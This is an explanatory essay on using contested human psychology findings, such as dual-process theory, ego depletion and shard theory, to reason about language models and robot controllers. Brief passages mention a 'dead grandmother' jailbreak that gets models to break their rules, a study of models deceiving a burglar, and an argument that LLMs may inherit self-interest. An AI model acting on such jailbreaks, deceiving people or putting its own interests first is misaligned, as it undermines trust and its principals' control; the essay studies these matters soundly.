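# Using contested psychology findings to reason about AI minds

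## Psychological ideas borrowed for AI, and the ways they are used

Researchers often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems with ideas that psychologists developed to explain people, such as fast and slow thinking, limited willpower, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) and confabulation (a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour). Some of these ideas did badly when other laboratories repeated the experiments behind them. Others are disputed as theories, and a few have held up well. AI researchers borrow them regardless, which raises the question of whether a conclusion about AI still holds when the human finding behind it weakens.

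A familiar example is the use of System 1 and System 2 to describe o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to write out its working before it answers. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown explained the model through the "classic notion of System 1 versus System 2 thinking in humans", in which System 1 is the automatic, instinctive response and System 2 is the slower one that works through a process. *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), goes further and describes o1, its successor o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as "closely mimicking the deliberate reasoning of System 2". It also says that System 2 leads to more accurate judgments and fewer biases.

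Large language models (LLMs) are easier to describe without the psychology. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers feed it a vast body of writing cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually does. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. It can help because each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use a sum worked out in line two when it writes line five. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement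 learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes the kind of text that led to them more likely. Lightman recalled reading chains in which o1 wrote that it had made a mistake, went back and tried another approach. Lightman had doubted that a next-token predictor would ever do this.

Dual-process theory, which described people before it was applied to AI, is a family of theories that divide human thinking into two kinds, one automatic and one deliberate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces its modern form to work from the 1970s onward. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1 and System 2, though many specialists now say Type 1 and Type 2 processing. The standard illustration is the bat-and-ball problem from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test of 2005. A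 bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. According to dual-process theory, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents immediately, and the people who reach 5 cents are mostly those who use System 2 to check the sum.

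Ego depletion is the claim that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task. For example, people who have just resisted a plate of biscuits should give up sooner on a hard puzzle. Psychologists attributed this to a limited store of willpower, but large replications later found a very small effect or none.

### Replication and effect size

A replication tests a claim again with independent evidence. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that no replication is exact. A team repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its example has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and either choice commits the team to a view of what the original finding was about. The most demanding kind of replication is a multi-lab replication, in which many laboratories run the same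 experiment to a plan fixed in advance and report the result whatever it is.

Psychologists compare results by effect size. The usual measure for two groups, d, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56 percent of the time at d = 0.2 and about 71 percent at d = 0.8, compared with 50 percent when the groups don't differ.

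Small samples give unreliable results because the average of a few people varies widely by chance. If an effect's true size is d = 0.2 and an experiment has 20 people in each group, chance typically shifts the measured d by about 0.3 in either direction. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, the measured d has to reach about 0.64. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this large less than one time in twenty. Fewer than one in ten such experiments reach that threshold. If journals publish only those, the published record exaggerates the effect at least threefold.

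The same filter lets through effects that do not exist. Suppose psychologists test 100 ideas with experiments of this size, and 10 of the ideas are right. About one of the 10 will reach significance, along with four or five of the 90 wrong ones, so most of the published findings will be false even if nobody cheats. With 400 people in each group, about eight of the 10 real effects would reach significance, along with the same four or five false ones. Researchers produce more false findings when they try several analyses and report the one that reached significance.

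Journals almost certainly filter for positive results. Tyner and colleagues listed every outcome in 200 papers and estimated that about 90 percent were significant. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) sampled 100 studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, and 97 of them had reported a positive result.

That second work is better known as the Reproducibility Project. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. If all 97 positive findings had been real and correctly measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but 35 (36 percent) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation r (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), halved from 0.40 to 0.20.

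Tyner and colleagues covered a wider range of research, testing 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. The replication rate was 55.1 percent across claims, or 49.3 percent when each paper counts once. The median r fell from 0.25 to 0.10, roughly equivalent to a fall from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 for two groups of equal size. The replication rates depend a good deal on how success is judged. Across the 13 criteria the team applied, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent.

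In the Reproducibility Project, 14 of 55 social psychology effects replicated (25 percent), compared with 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology (50 percent). Interaction effects, where one factor changes the influence of another, replicated in 22 percent of cases, and simpler effects in 47 percent. Surprising findings also replicated less often than unsurprising ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Psychology Research Is Mostly Fine* argues that the crisis belongs mainly to social psychology, and above all to research on social priming, the study of how seemingly trivial cues shift behaviour. That ranking is fair, but half of the cognitive effects failed too. The average effect size (r) fell by about 0.2 in both fields, though cognitive effects started out larger and so kept a larger share of their original size. Across whole disciplines, Tyner and colleagues found replication rates ranging from 42.5 percent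 in economics to 63.1 percent in education, with psychology at 49.0 percent. The education figure rests on only 13 papers, and chance could easily account for all the differences between disciplines.

*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the 2026 study, objects that nobody can call a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. This is a reasonable objection to how psychologists judge their own field, but it matters less to someone who wants to borrow a finding. A positive result picked at random from this literature has about an even chance of replicating, and if it does, the effect will probably be smaller than first reported. These odds are only a starting point, and a finding with its own record of replications should get its own estimate.

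### Effect, construct and theory

A psychological finding usually combines several claims, and even a perfect replication record would not settle all of them. The effect is a measured difference between conditions, the construct is the mental quantity that the difference is said to reveal, and the theory is the account of why the effect occurs. In ego depletion, the effect is that people quit a puzzle sooner after resisting biscuits, the construct is willpower, and the theory is that willpower draws on a store that runs down with use. In the bat-and-ball problem, the effect is that many people answer 10 cents, the construct is cognitive reflection, a disposition to check one's first answer, and the explanation is dual-process theory.

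Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose resisting biscuits turns out not to affect how people do on the puzzle. People may still differ in willpower, and a store of willpower might still exist if turning down a biscuit takes too little effort to drain it. The result would weaken the case for the store without refuting it.

The weak point in the bat-and-ball problem could be the construct. Many people do answer 10 cents, but the test may partly measure skill with numbers, in which case its name is misleading. That would not change the answers people give or refute dual-process theory, which also rests on other evidence. The theory could also be wrong. According to *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026), the existence of two distinct systems is in question. If the doubters are right, people will still answer 10 cents, and some will still check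 their answers more than others.

Replication directly tests whether an effect recurs, but only indirectly tests the explanation for it or the validity of the measure. The Open Science Collaboration noted of its own results that a rival explanation for an original finding could also explain a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues add that an original study and its replication may use the same faulty measure, so their results could agree even though neither study measured what it was meant to.

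A language model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem shows the same effect as people who give that intuitive wrong answer. The answer alone doesn't establish that the model lacks anything worth calling reflection, and it is even weaker evidence that the model contains anything like two systems.

### Four uses of a human finding

AI researchers use findings about human psychology in four ways: as evidence that an AI has the same trait humans have, as hypotheses to test, as vocabulary, and as designs to copy. A sentence like "o1 has System 2" can serve any of these purposes, so the wording alone rarely shows which one the writer means.

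A writer who uses the finding as evidence reasons from people to the machine: people who deliberate make fewer biased judgments, o1 deliberates, so o1 makes fewer biased judgments. Li and colleagues come close to this argument. They hold that System 2 makes human decisions more accurate and less biased, that reasoning models emulate System 2, and that working step by step lets the models reach "more accurate and rational decisions". They can cite benchmark scores that measure the models themselves on mathematics and code. But a reader who relies on the System 2 label to conclude that the models are less biased has evidence only about people.

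Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, consider it a fallacy about their own theory to equate intuitive (Type 1) thinking with bad thinking and deliberate (Type 2) thinking with correct answers, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports. Reasoning models don't always do better than non-reasoning ones either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what someone else believes or wants, and found that a non-reasoning model with a simple prompt to think step by step could outperform reasoning models.

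Some writers instead infer the trait from performance. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) notes that several papers had declared that LLMs had System 2 capabilities after the models did well at calculation and analytical reasoning. The measurements may be sound, but there is a risk that readers will then credit the models with everything else that psychologists associate with System 2 in people.

A psychological finding needs less support when it is used only to suggest a hypothesis. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models of various sizes tasks from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The human results suggested what to look for, and the models' answers provided the evidence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studies nudges, which are changes in how a screen presents options that steer a choice without ruling anything out.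 Developers can set the reasoning effort of many current models anywhere from none to high, and the paper likens the lowest setting to System 1 and the highest to System 2. This analogy leads to the testable prediction that a nudge should steer an AI agent less when its reasoning effort is high. The paper also notes a limit of the analogy, which is that people shift between fast and slow thinking as the situation demands, while LLMs do not switch by themselves in the same way.

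When a psychological idea is used as vocabulary, it only supplies names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls fast AI models "System 1 models", and *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) classes translation and question answering as "System 1 tasks". Brown's explanation of o1 mostly uses "System 1" and "System 2" in this way, and would still work without them. After mentioning the two systems, Brown explained that more thinking time doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan but does help with a Sudoku, because a correct solution is hard to find and easy to recognise.

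The word "system" suggests separate parts, and Brown said in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that the analogy can mislead in this way. Fast and slow modes in LLMs are not independent, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. Brown guessed that the same training applied to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have achieved almost nothing.

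A definition can also be mistaken for a finding. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models human thought with LLM processes, representing fast thinking by short chains of thought and slow thinking by long ones. The paper states that it captures the difference "by construction", so this match cannot count as evidence that people and LLMs think alike.

Finally, engineers can model a system on human thinking because the design might work. *ThinkSum* (2022) used a controller that handles probabilistic inference to guide a language model that supplies quick associations, and compared this to System 2 guiding System 1. *To Think or Not To Think* proposes a similar design for future models, with a fast component that suggests answers and a slow one that checks them. Such a design works if the combined system does better on the task than the language model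 alone.

A failed replication weakens the evidential use most, as a rough calculation shows. Let h be the probability that the human finding is real, t the probability that it carries over to the AI if it is real, and b the probability that the AI would have the trait anyway, for unrelated reasons. Confidence that the AI has the trait is then ht + (1 − ht)b. With illustrative values of t = 0.5 and b = 0.1, confidence is about 50 percent when the human finding looks solid (h = 0.9). If a large replication fails and h drops to 0.1, confidence falls to about 15 percent, not far above the 10 percent that someone who had never heard of the human finding would start with. The AI might still have the trait, but there is little reason left to think so.

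Replication is only one of two things the evidential use needs. Even with h at 1.0, the formula gives a confidence of just 55 percent, because t is still 0.5, and no experiment on people alone can raise t.

Researchers who treated the finding as a hypothesis and then tested the AI are in a much better position. If an agent resists nudges at high reasoning effort, that result stands even if the human finding fails to replicate. However, the hypothesis was less likely from the start than they had supposed, so a single positive result from a small test deserves more suspicion. They also can't call the behaviour human-like if people turn out not to behave that way.

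The failure of a psychology finding does little harm to vocabulary borrowed from it, provided the writer defines each term by what the model does. Calling a model that answers quickly a "System 1 model" doesn't depend on any experiment on people. "Depleted" is a riskier word for a model whose answers get worse over a long session, because it implies that some store has run low, and the evidence for that cause came from the human studies. If a design was copied from psychology, the failure removes its original motivation but doesn't change its test scores. A controller that improves a language model's answers will still improve them even if people have no System 2.

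## The case for treating people as evidence about AI

Experiments on people can't establish by themselves that a human trait carries over to a machine, so reasoning from people to AI also requires an argument that the two are alike. AI researchers have offered two such arguments. The value-formation argument is that people are the only general intelligences whose values anyone can study, and that human values probably form through much the same kind of learning that engineers use on neural networks. The human-text argument is that LLMs learn from human writing and pick up human patterns of behaviour from it. Either argument could hold without the other. Value formation in people could be informative about a robot that learned everything by trial and error, without any human text, and the human-text argument would apply to an LLM even if its way of learning had nothing in common with a brain's.

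### People as the only working example

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made the value-formation argument in a 2022 essay, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and much of the earlier work on it dealt with idealised agents. A typical problem was how to make an agent defined by a formula value diamonds and keep valuing them after it adopts a better model of physics. Turner and Pope saw little reason to expect a solution for such an agent to work for any mind that engineers will build.

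People already solve the puzzle. A jeweller who learns that diamonds consist of carbon atoms still wants diamonds. People also come to love their own children and friends, although no gene describes any particular child or friend. Some process in the brain produces these attachments within a single lifetime, so the question of how it works must have an answer. That answer is useful for AI only if researchers can understand, and engineers can reproduce, at least the important parts of the process. This doesn't require rerunning evolution, and defenders of the argument point out that the Wright brothers did not have to breed birds. The aerodynamics that keeps birds up also works for aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can do.

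Critics reply that people are a poor model for AI. People treat one another decently partly because they have roughly equal power, and they treat animals, which have much less power, much worse. A very powerful AI might treat people as people treat animals. Defenders answer that some people do care about animals, and many parents care deeply about infants who are entirely at their mercy, so some mechanism must produce concern for the weak. One defender added that picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024), and argued that the large differences among people suggest engineers could push the same mechanism further. The arithmetic is right, but it describes only differences among people, and nobody knows whether whatever makes the kindest person kind would keep working far outside the human range.

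In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety, Pope gave a weak reason and a strong reason for studying human values. The weak reason is that anyone who wants AI to respect human values should know what they are and how they arise, which is true however AI works. The strong reason is that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the human one. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painter who repeats the original process also reproduces the texture of the brushwork, which the photographer may not have thought to record. Human values may likewise have features nobody has noticed, and a developer who trains only for the known ones would miss them.

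Filan objected that a camera gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope conceded that the analogy breaks down there, but thought AI developers had no equivalent of the camera, because only deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was producing capable systems. Pope's strong reason is the more interesting of the two, and also the more vulnerable, because if researchers have misunderstood the human process, developers who follow their account won't be reproducing that process.

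### Shard theory

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of how people form values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuits. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, so similar thoughts come more readily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends whenever friends are relevant.

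An adult has many shards, and decisions result from their combined influence. A person might care a lot about honesty at work and hardly think of it during a card game. Turner and Pope estimate that most shards optimise for something only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and they don't regard shards as little agents with their own plans.

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes this in machine learning terms. The subcortex, which lies beneath the brain's outer layer, contains hardwired circuits that deliver reward. The neocortex, which makes up most of the outer layer, starts out close to random and becomes the trained model. It learns partly by predicting the next sensory input and partly from the rewards.

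One consequence is that people come to value the things that led to reward more than reward itself. Shard theorists use this to explain why hardly anyone wants to wirehead, meaning to have electrodes implanted that stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. People grow up with no opportunity to do it. By the time they understand the idea, they already care about friends, work and children, and those shards weigh against it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller was not persuaded, because billions of people do exploit their reward systems through drugs, games and social media. He wanted to know why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. Part of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "wireheading", but Miller has a point about the differences between people, because a theory that explains both resisting temptation and giving in to it needs to predict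 which will happen.

The theory's most contested premise is that the genome supplies only "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" and leaves the rest to learning. The argument for this premise is that genes can't directly connect the concept of death to a fear circuit, because children aren't born with the concept and the neurons involved when they learn it probably differ from child to child. Genes can connect a sweet taste to a reward circuit because the taste receptors on the tongue are in a predictable place. On this view, an abstract fear has to develop indirectly, through simple innate rewards and experience.

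### The objection from heritability

Miller set out the main objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Because of this twofold difference, the simplest method measures how strongly each kind of twin correlates on the trait and doubles the difference. If identical twins correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins at 0.40, the estimated heritability is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

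Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, which found an average heritability of 49 percent and usually a negligible effect of the twins' shared family environment. The heritability of political values is about 40 percent. Miller also argued that if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and experience did everything afterwards, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Brain imaging studies also find genetic influence on the wiring of the whole neocortex, which is hard to reconcile with a neocortex that starts out random.

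Shard theorists accept most of these findings but deny that the findings conflict with their theory. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes influence values, and rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner pointed out that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, although evolution had little reason to build in mathematics. Genes could affect mathematical ability by changing how well certain brain regions learn, and they could affect values in the same indirect way.

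Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose picture of the brain was a major source for shard theory, offered an explanation for the rise with age. Suppose Alice was born with reward circuits that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but had a sheltered childhood and never heard any, so Alice couldn't have been an authoritarian child. As an adult, Alice meets more people and hears more ideas, including ones that suit those circuits, so the genetic difference shows up late. Byrnes also thought Miller had overlooked that the premise only calls the neocortex *locally* random. The genome can lay out the large-scale wiring and still leave the detailed connections to learning, much as an engineer fixes which layers of an artificial network connect to which before training starts.

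Miller replied that the genome can guide development, in a normal environment, towards an animal that avoids getting killed without specifying the concept of death, and that evolution has done this in thousands of species. Turner agreed that evolution makes people afraid when death is likely, but did not think this showed that genes can specify a circuit for the abstract idea of death.

The replies successfully defend the theory. Heritability measures whether differences between people follow differences in their genes, and they could do so whether genes build values directly or only adjust the rewards and the learning. The heritability estimates are also open to dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, notes that these studies count interactions between genes and the shared family environment as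 heritability. For example, a gene might make people devout only if they grow up in a religious home. Identical twins raised together share both the gene and the home, while fraternal twins share the home but often differ in the gene, so the twin method would attribute the whole effect to genes.

The replies do create a problem for anyone who wants to copy the human process into a machine. If genes have tuned human rewards and learning in detail, an AI with cruder settings might end up with quite different values, even if it learned the way shard theory describes. One sympathetic commenter asked how far the settings could be from human ones before the AI stopped sharing human values in general. Twin studies can't answer that, because everyone in them has a human brain. Turner considered the premise inessential to the rest of the theory, but said that if it were false, other influences on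 human values would become more likely and the theory's account of those values would deserve less weight.

### From brains to trained networks

Shard theory makes claims about both people and artificial networks, and evidence for one set of claims can't substitute for evidence about the other. The claims about people are that the neocortex learns most of its detailed circuitry from scratch, that hardwired circuits supply the reward, and that human values are the resulting shards. Twin studies, brain imaging and research on child development bear on these claims.

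The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will give a network many context-dependent tendencies rather than a single goal of maximizing reward. Pope observed that developers trained GPT-4 to reduce its errors in predicting text, but GPT-4 doesn't try to reduce those errors when someone asks it for help. Shard theorists also expect trained networks to have conflicting values and to be unsure what they value, as people often are. Researchers can test these predictions by training networks and watching what they do in unfamiliar situations. If networks did behave this way, the finding would still be valid even if Miller were right about people.

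The claim that brains and artificial networks learn in similar ways connects the theory's two halves. On AXRP, Pope described a "startling degree of convergence" between them. A brain learns mostly by predicting its senses, with reward steering the result, and an LLM learns mostly by predicting text, with some reinforcement learning on top. The resemblance is real but very general. A brain's reward circuits operate throughout life, whereas an LLM usually gets reinforcement learning only after most of its training on text prediction. Byrnes also pointed out that AI developers can choose the reward and deliver it whenever they like, while parents have no such access to a child's brain. Pope warned in the same interview that deep learning, including human learning, is very difficult to reason about by analogy.

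The value-formation argument therefore gives some support to inferences from people to AI about how rewards shape values. It gives almost none to inferences about the bat-and-ball problem or willpower, since two systems can both learn from prediction and reward and still make different mistakes. Psychology's failed replications do little to weaken the argument, because it relies on neuroscience and the theory of reinforcement learning rather than on experiments like those on ego depletion.

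### Learning from human text

According to the human-text argument, an LLM learns to continue the writing of many kinds of people because it is trained to predict text. For example, representing what each person in a quarrel wants and how angry people talk helps it predict the next line. If the assistant that users meet is in effect one of the characters the LLM has learned to write, knowledge of human characters should help predict what the assistant does.

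Roger Dearnaley's *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* (2024) presents a strong form of the argument. Dearnaley argues that LLMs act like agents only because they learned to imitate human agents, whereas a network trained on weather data simulates weather. Human psychology should therefore apply to agents built on LLMs, and apply better as larger models simulate people more accurately. Dearnaley expects these agents to reproduce human cognitive biases and respond to emotional appeals. As evidence for the latter, the essay cites emotional wording that changes a model's answers and a well-known trick in which users get a model to break its rules by invoking a dead grandmother.

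Dearnaley doesn't find the resemblance reassuring. People often cooperate, but they nearly always keep some concern for themselves, and those with unchecked power have a terrible record. Dearnaley calls people who cooperate in this way allied with others rather than aligned with them. An aligned AI would care about itself only as far as this helped the people it served, which almost no human does. Someone who accepts the human-text argument should therefore expect an LLM to inherit self-interest along with kindness, unless further training removes the self-interest.

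Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a newer version of this case in *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They propose that LLMs learn to simulate many characters during text prediction, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about AI psychology in human terms and adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. In a shorter public account, also called *The persona selection model*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude once promised to deliver snacks to staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Probably no one trained Claude to say this, but a character drawn from human writing might well say it, since most such characters have bodies.

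*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) connects this argument to the one about value formation. It suggests that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn largely through language, and that simpler rewards then tie these concepts to behaviour. If so, the text that LLMs learn from would already contain a large part of what human values consist of. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

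How closely LLMs follow human psychology is an open question. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. Reinforcement learning could widen the gap, because rewards for solving problems can favour behaviour that no human writer ever showed. Dearnaley's analysis therefore applies most directly to a network that has only learned to predict text. For models that get more of this training, the human-text argument should apply less well and shard theory should apply better.

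Advocates of machine psychology, the study of AI systems with experiments designed for people, defend it on weaker assumptions than the human-text argument requires. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) recommend the approach because LLMs have abilities that nobody designed, are too complicated to predict from their internal numbers, and often belong to companies that don't disclose how they work. Outsiders can still vary the input and record the output. The aim is to understand what produces a behaviour well enough to predict how the model will act in other situations and where it will fail, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

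An experimenter in this tradition predicts one behaviour if the model has some capacity and another if it doesn't. A model may show the first behaviour for a different reason, such as remembering the published experiment, so the experimenter needs controls and newly written tasks. A model with the capacity may also fail because the prompt is confusing, just as people who know arithmetic still make mistakes on easy sums. Hagendorff and colleagues put less trust in questionnaires that ask a model to describe itself, because the answers change with the prompt.

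None of this requires a model to work like a person internally. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested whether models would direct a burglar to the wrong room, and counted doing so as deception without attributing intention to the models. Biologists do the same when they describe an animal as deceiving a rival. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that psychological terms can improve an explanation even when nothing in the network corresponds neatly to them, and note that the same is true of mental terms and the brain.

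The human-text argument has the same limit. Training on human writing is a good reason to expect human-like output, but many mechanisms could produce that output. For example, a model might write irritable remarks after several failed attempts at a task. A person who did this might need a rest, but the model may produce such remarks only because they tend to follow repeated failures in human writing, and deleting the failed attempts from its input might stop them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments with interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, because behaviour alone isn't enough to tell such explanations apart.

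By the same argument, a model should also resemble people as they appear in writing, which includes false beliefs about people. Novels, self-help books and old textbooks describe willpower as something that runs out. A model that learned from them might give up on a puzzle after turning down a biscuit, even though real people don't. A failed replication would not make that behaviour much less likely, because the model would have learned it from those texts, which are still in its training data.

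## The case for borrowing the vocabulary without the findings

The value-formation and human-text arguments both try to justify inferences from people to machines. Many AI researchers who write about System 1 and System 2 don't need such an argument, because they use the terms only as names for fast and slow processes in a machine, or as a hint about how to build one. On this view, "System 2" could be a good name for a slow search program even if psychologists gave up dual-process theory. Several working systems support this view, but writers who borrow the names sometimes borrow psychological claims as well.

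### A fast network and a slow search

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) started from how people improve at board games. A good player's intuition picks out a few promising moves for closer analysis. Study improves the intuition, and better intuition makes the next analysis more productive. They built this loop into a program for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

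Their method, expert iteration, pairs a neural network (the fast "apprentice") with a tree search (the slow "expert"). The network gives each move in a position a probability, without looking ahead. The search simulates 10,000 continuations, concentrating on the moves that have worked out best so far. In each round of training, the network plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the search analyses each one. A new network then learns to predict how the search divided its simulations among the moves. The search uses this new network to choose which moves to explore first, which makes it a stronger expert for the next round.

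The search scores a move by its average result so far, plus a bonus if the search has rarely tried it. The network adds a further bonus of 100 × p/(n + 1), where p is the network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with p = 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, which shrinks to 0.3 after 99 tries. By then the simulated games count for much more, so the search can correct a bad initial estimate from the network.

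Even before the full loop began, a search guided by a network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without one. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56 percent. Later in training, the fast network alone comfortably outperformed the slow experts of earlier rounds. The finished program also won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. These games were played on a small 9 × 9 board, and the stronger MoHex 2.0 was not available for comparison.

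Dual-process theory gave Anthony and colleagues the idea for their algorithm, but the evidence that it worked came from games of Hex, so these results don't depend on whether people have two systems. They describe human System 2 as conscious and unique to humans, whereas their slow system was an ordinary search algorithm that took 0.3 seconds per move. They also point out that a simpler search in the same loop would give a version of policy iteration, an older reinforcement learning method, so someone could have reached the algorithm without any psychology. DeepMind independently developed a version for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, and trained it with about 100,000 times more computation. Iterated amplification, a proposal for aligning AI systems, has a similar structure.

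### From a research programme to a label for language models

Bengio (2019) used the terms System 1 and System 2 to lay out a research programme in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote lecture at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. One slide labelled System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 "Future DL". The networks of the time did well at perception and other tasks that people perform intuitively, but they needed too many examples, made stupid errors and coped badly with situations unlike their training data. Bengio wanted networks that could plan, reason about causes and recombine familiar concepts in new ways, as a person does when they use a headrest to break a car window and escape.

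Bengio proposed specific designs for this in the lecture. One was the "consciousness prior", in which a network has a large internal state but attends to only a few elements of it at a time, as a person does in a conscious thought. The assumption is that useful knowledge often links just a few things. Anyone who knows that a ball has been dropped can predict that it will hit the ground, whatever else is in the room. A network built to look for such simple links should have less to relearn when one part of its world changes. He also proposed networks made of modules that work mostly separately and combine as needed, and reported that an early version generalized better to unfamiliar conditions.

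The programme was motivated partly by the claim that humans use System 2 to deal with unfamiliar conditions. Bengio stated this claim in slides for a later talk and asked how to build the same principles into deep learning. If the claim is wrong, the programme loses some of its appeal. However, Bengio (2020), in *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, gave a reason for borrowing from people that depends less on psychology. No learning method can do well on every problem, so every designer has to build in assumptions, and deep learning already contains some inspired by human cognition. A mistaken theory of human thought could still suggest a useful assumption, and engineers would find out by testing it.

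By 2025 researchers were applying the names to language models. Li and colleagues liken models such as GPT-4o, which answer without long working, to System 1, and reasoning models such as o1 to System 2. They count logic programs from the 1960s, tree search and reinforcement learning among "early System 2 technologies". The term "System 2", which had named Bengio's research plan, was now used for the results of a different one. The two overlap only modestly. LLMs rely on attention, which was central to the lecture, but o1 came from training a language model to write long chains of thought, not from recombining modules or looking for sparse causal links.

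### A robot with two speeds

The names fit robot controllers better than they fit language models, because many of these controllers have separate fast and slow parts. Designers split them this way because vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take images, contain a lot of information about everyday objects but run too slowly to control a hand. According to *OpenHelix* (2025), a survey of two-speed controllers, the robot model RT-2 produced between one and three actions a second with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and about five with 5 billion. A small specialised model produced about 50 a second.

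In February 2025, the robotics company Figure announced *Helix*, a controller that combines the two kinds of model. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction into one list of numbers. One such instruction was "Pick up the desert item", and the robot picked up a toy cactus. System 1 is a network with 80 million parameters that reads the latest list along with fresh camera images and sends 200 commands a second to the robot's upper body.

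Each part runs on its own processor and doesn't wait for the other, so System 1 always works from a slightly outdated plan. To prepare it for this, the engineers built the same delay into its training. They also trained the two parts together, using errors in the robot's movements to adjust the planner as well as the motor network.

Helix owes little to any theory of the mind. Its "slow" thinking takes about an eighth of a second, and its System 2 passes on numbers without writing out any reasoning. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar controller from NVIDIA and credits Kahneman with the inspiration. The controller's System 2 runs 10 times a second and its System 1 runs 120 times. System 1, the supposedly intuitive part, is the one that works in stages, starting with random noise and refining it over four steps into a sequence of 16 actions. System 2 passes on numbers from its 12th layer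 instead of completing its computation. NVIDIA's engineers chose a middle layer because the robot then ran faster and succeeded more often.

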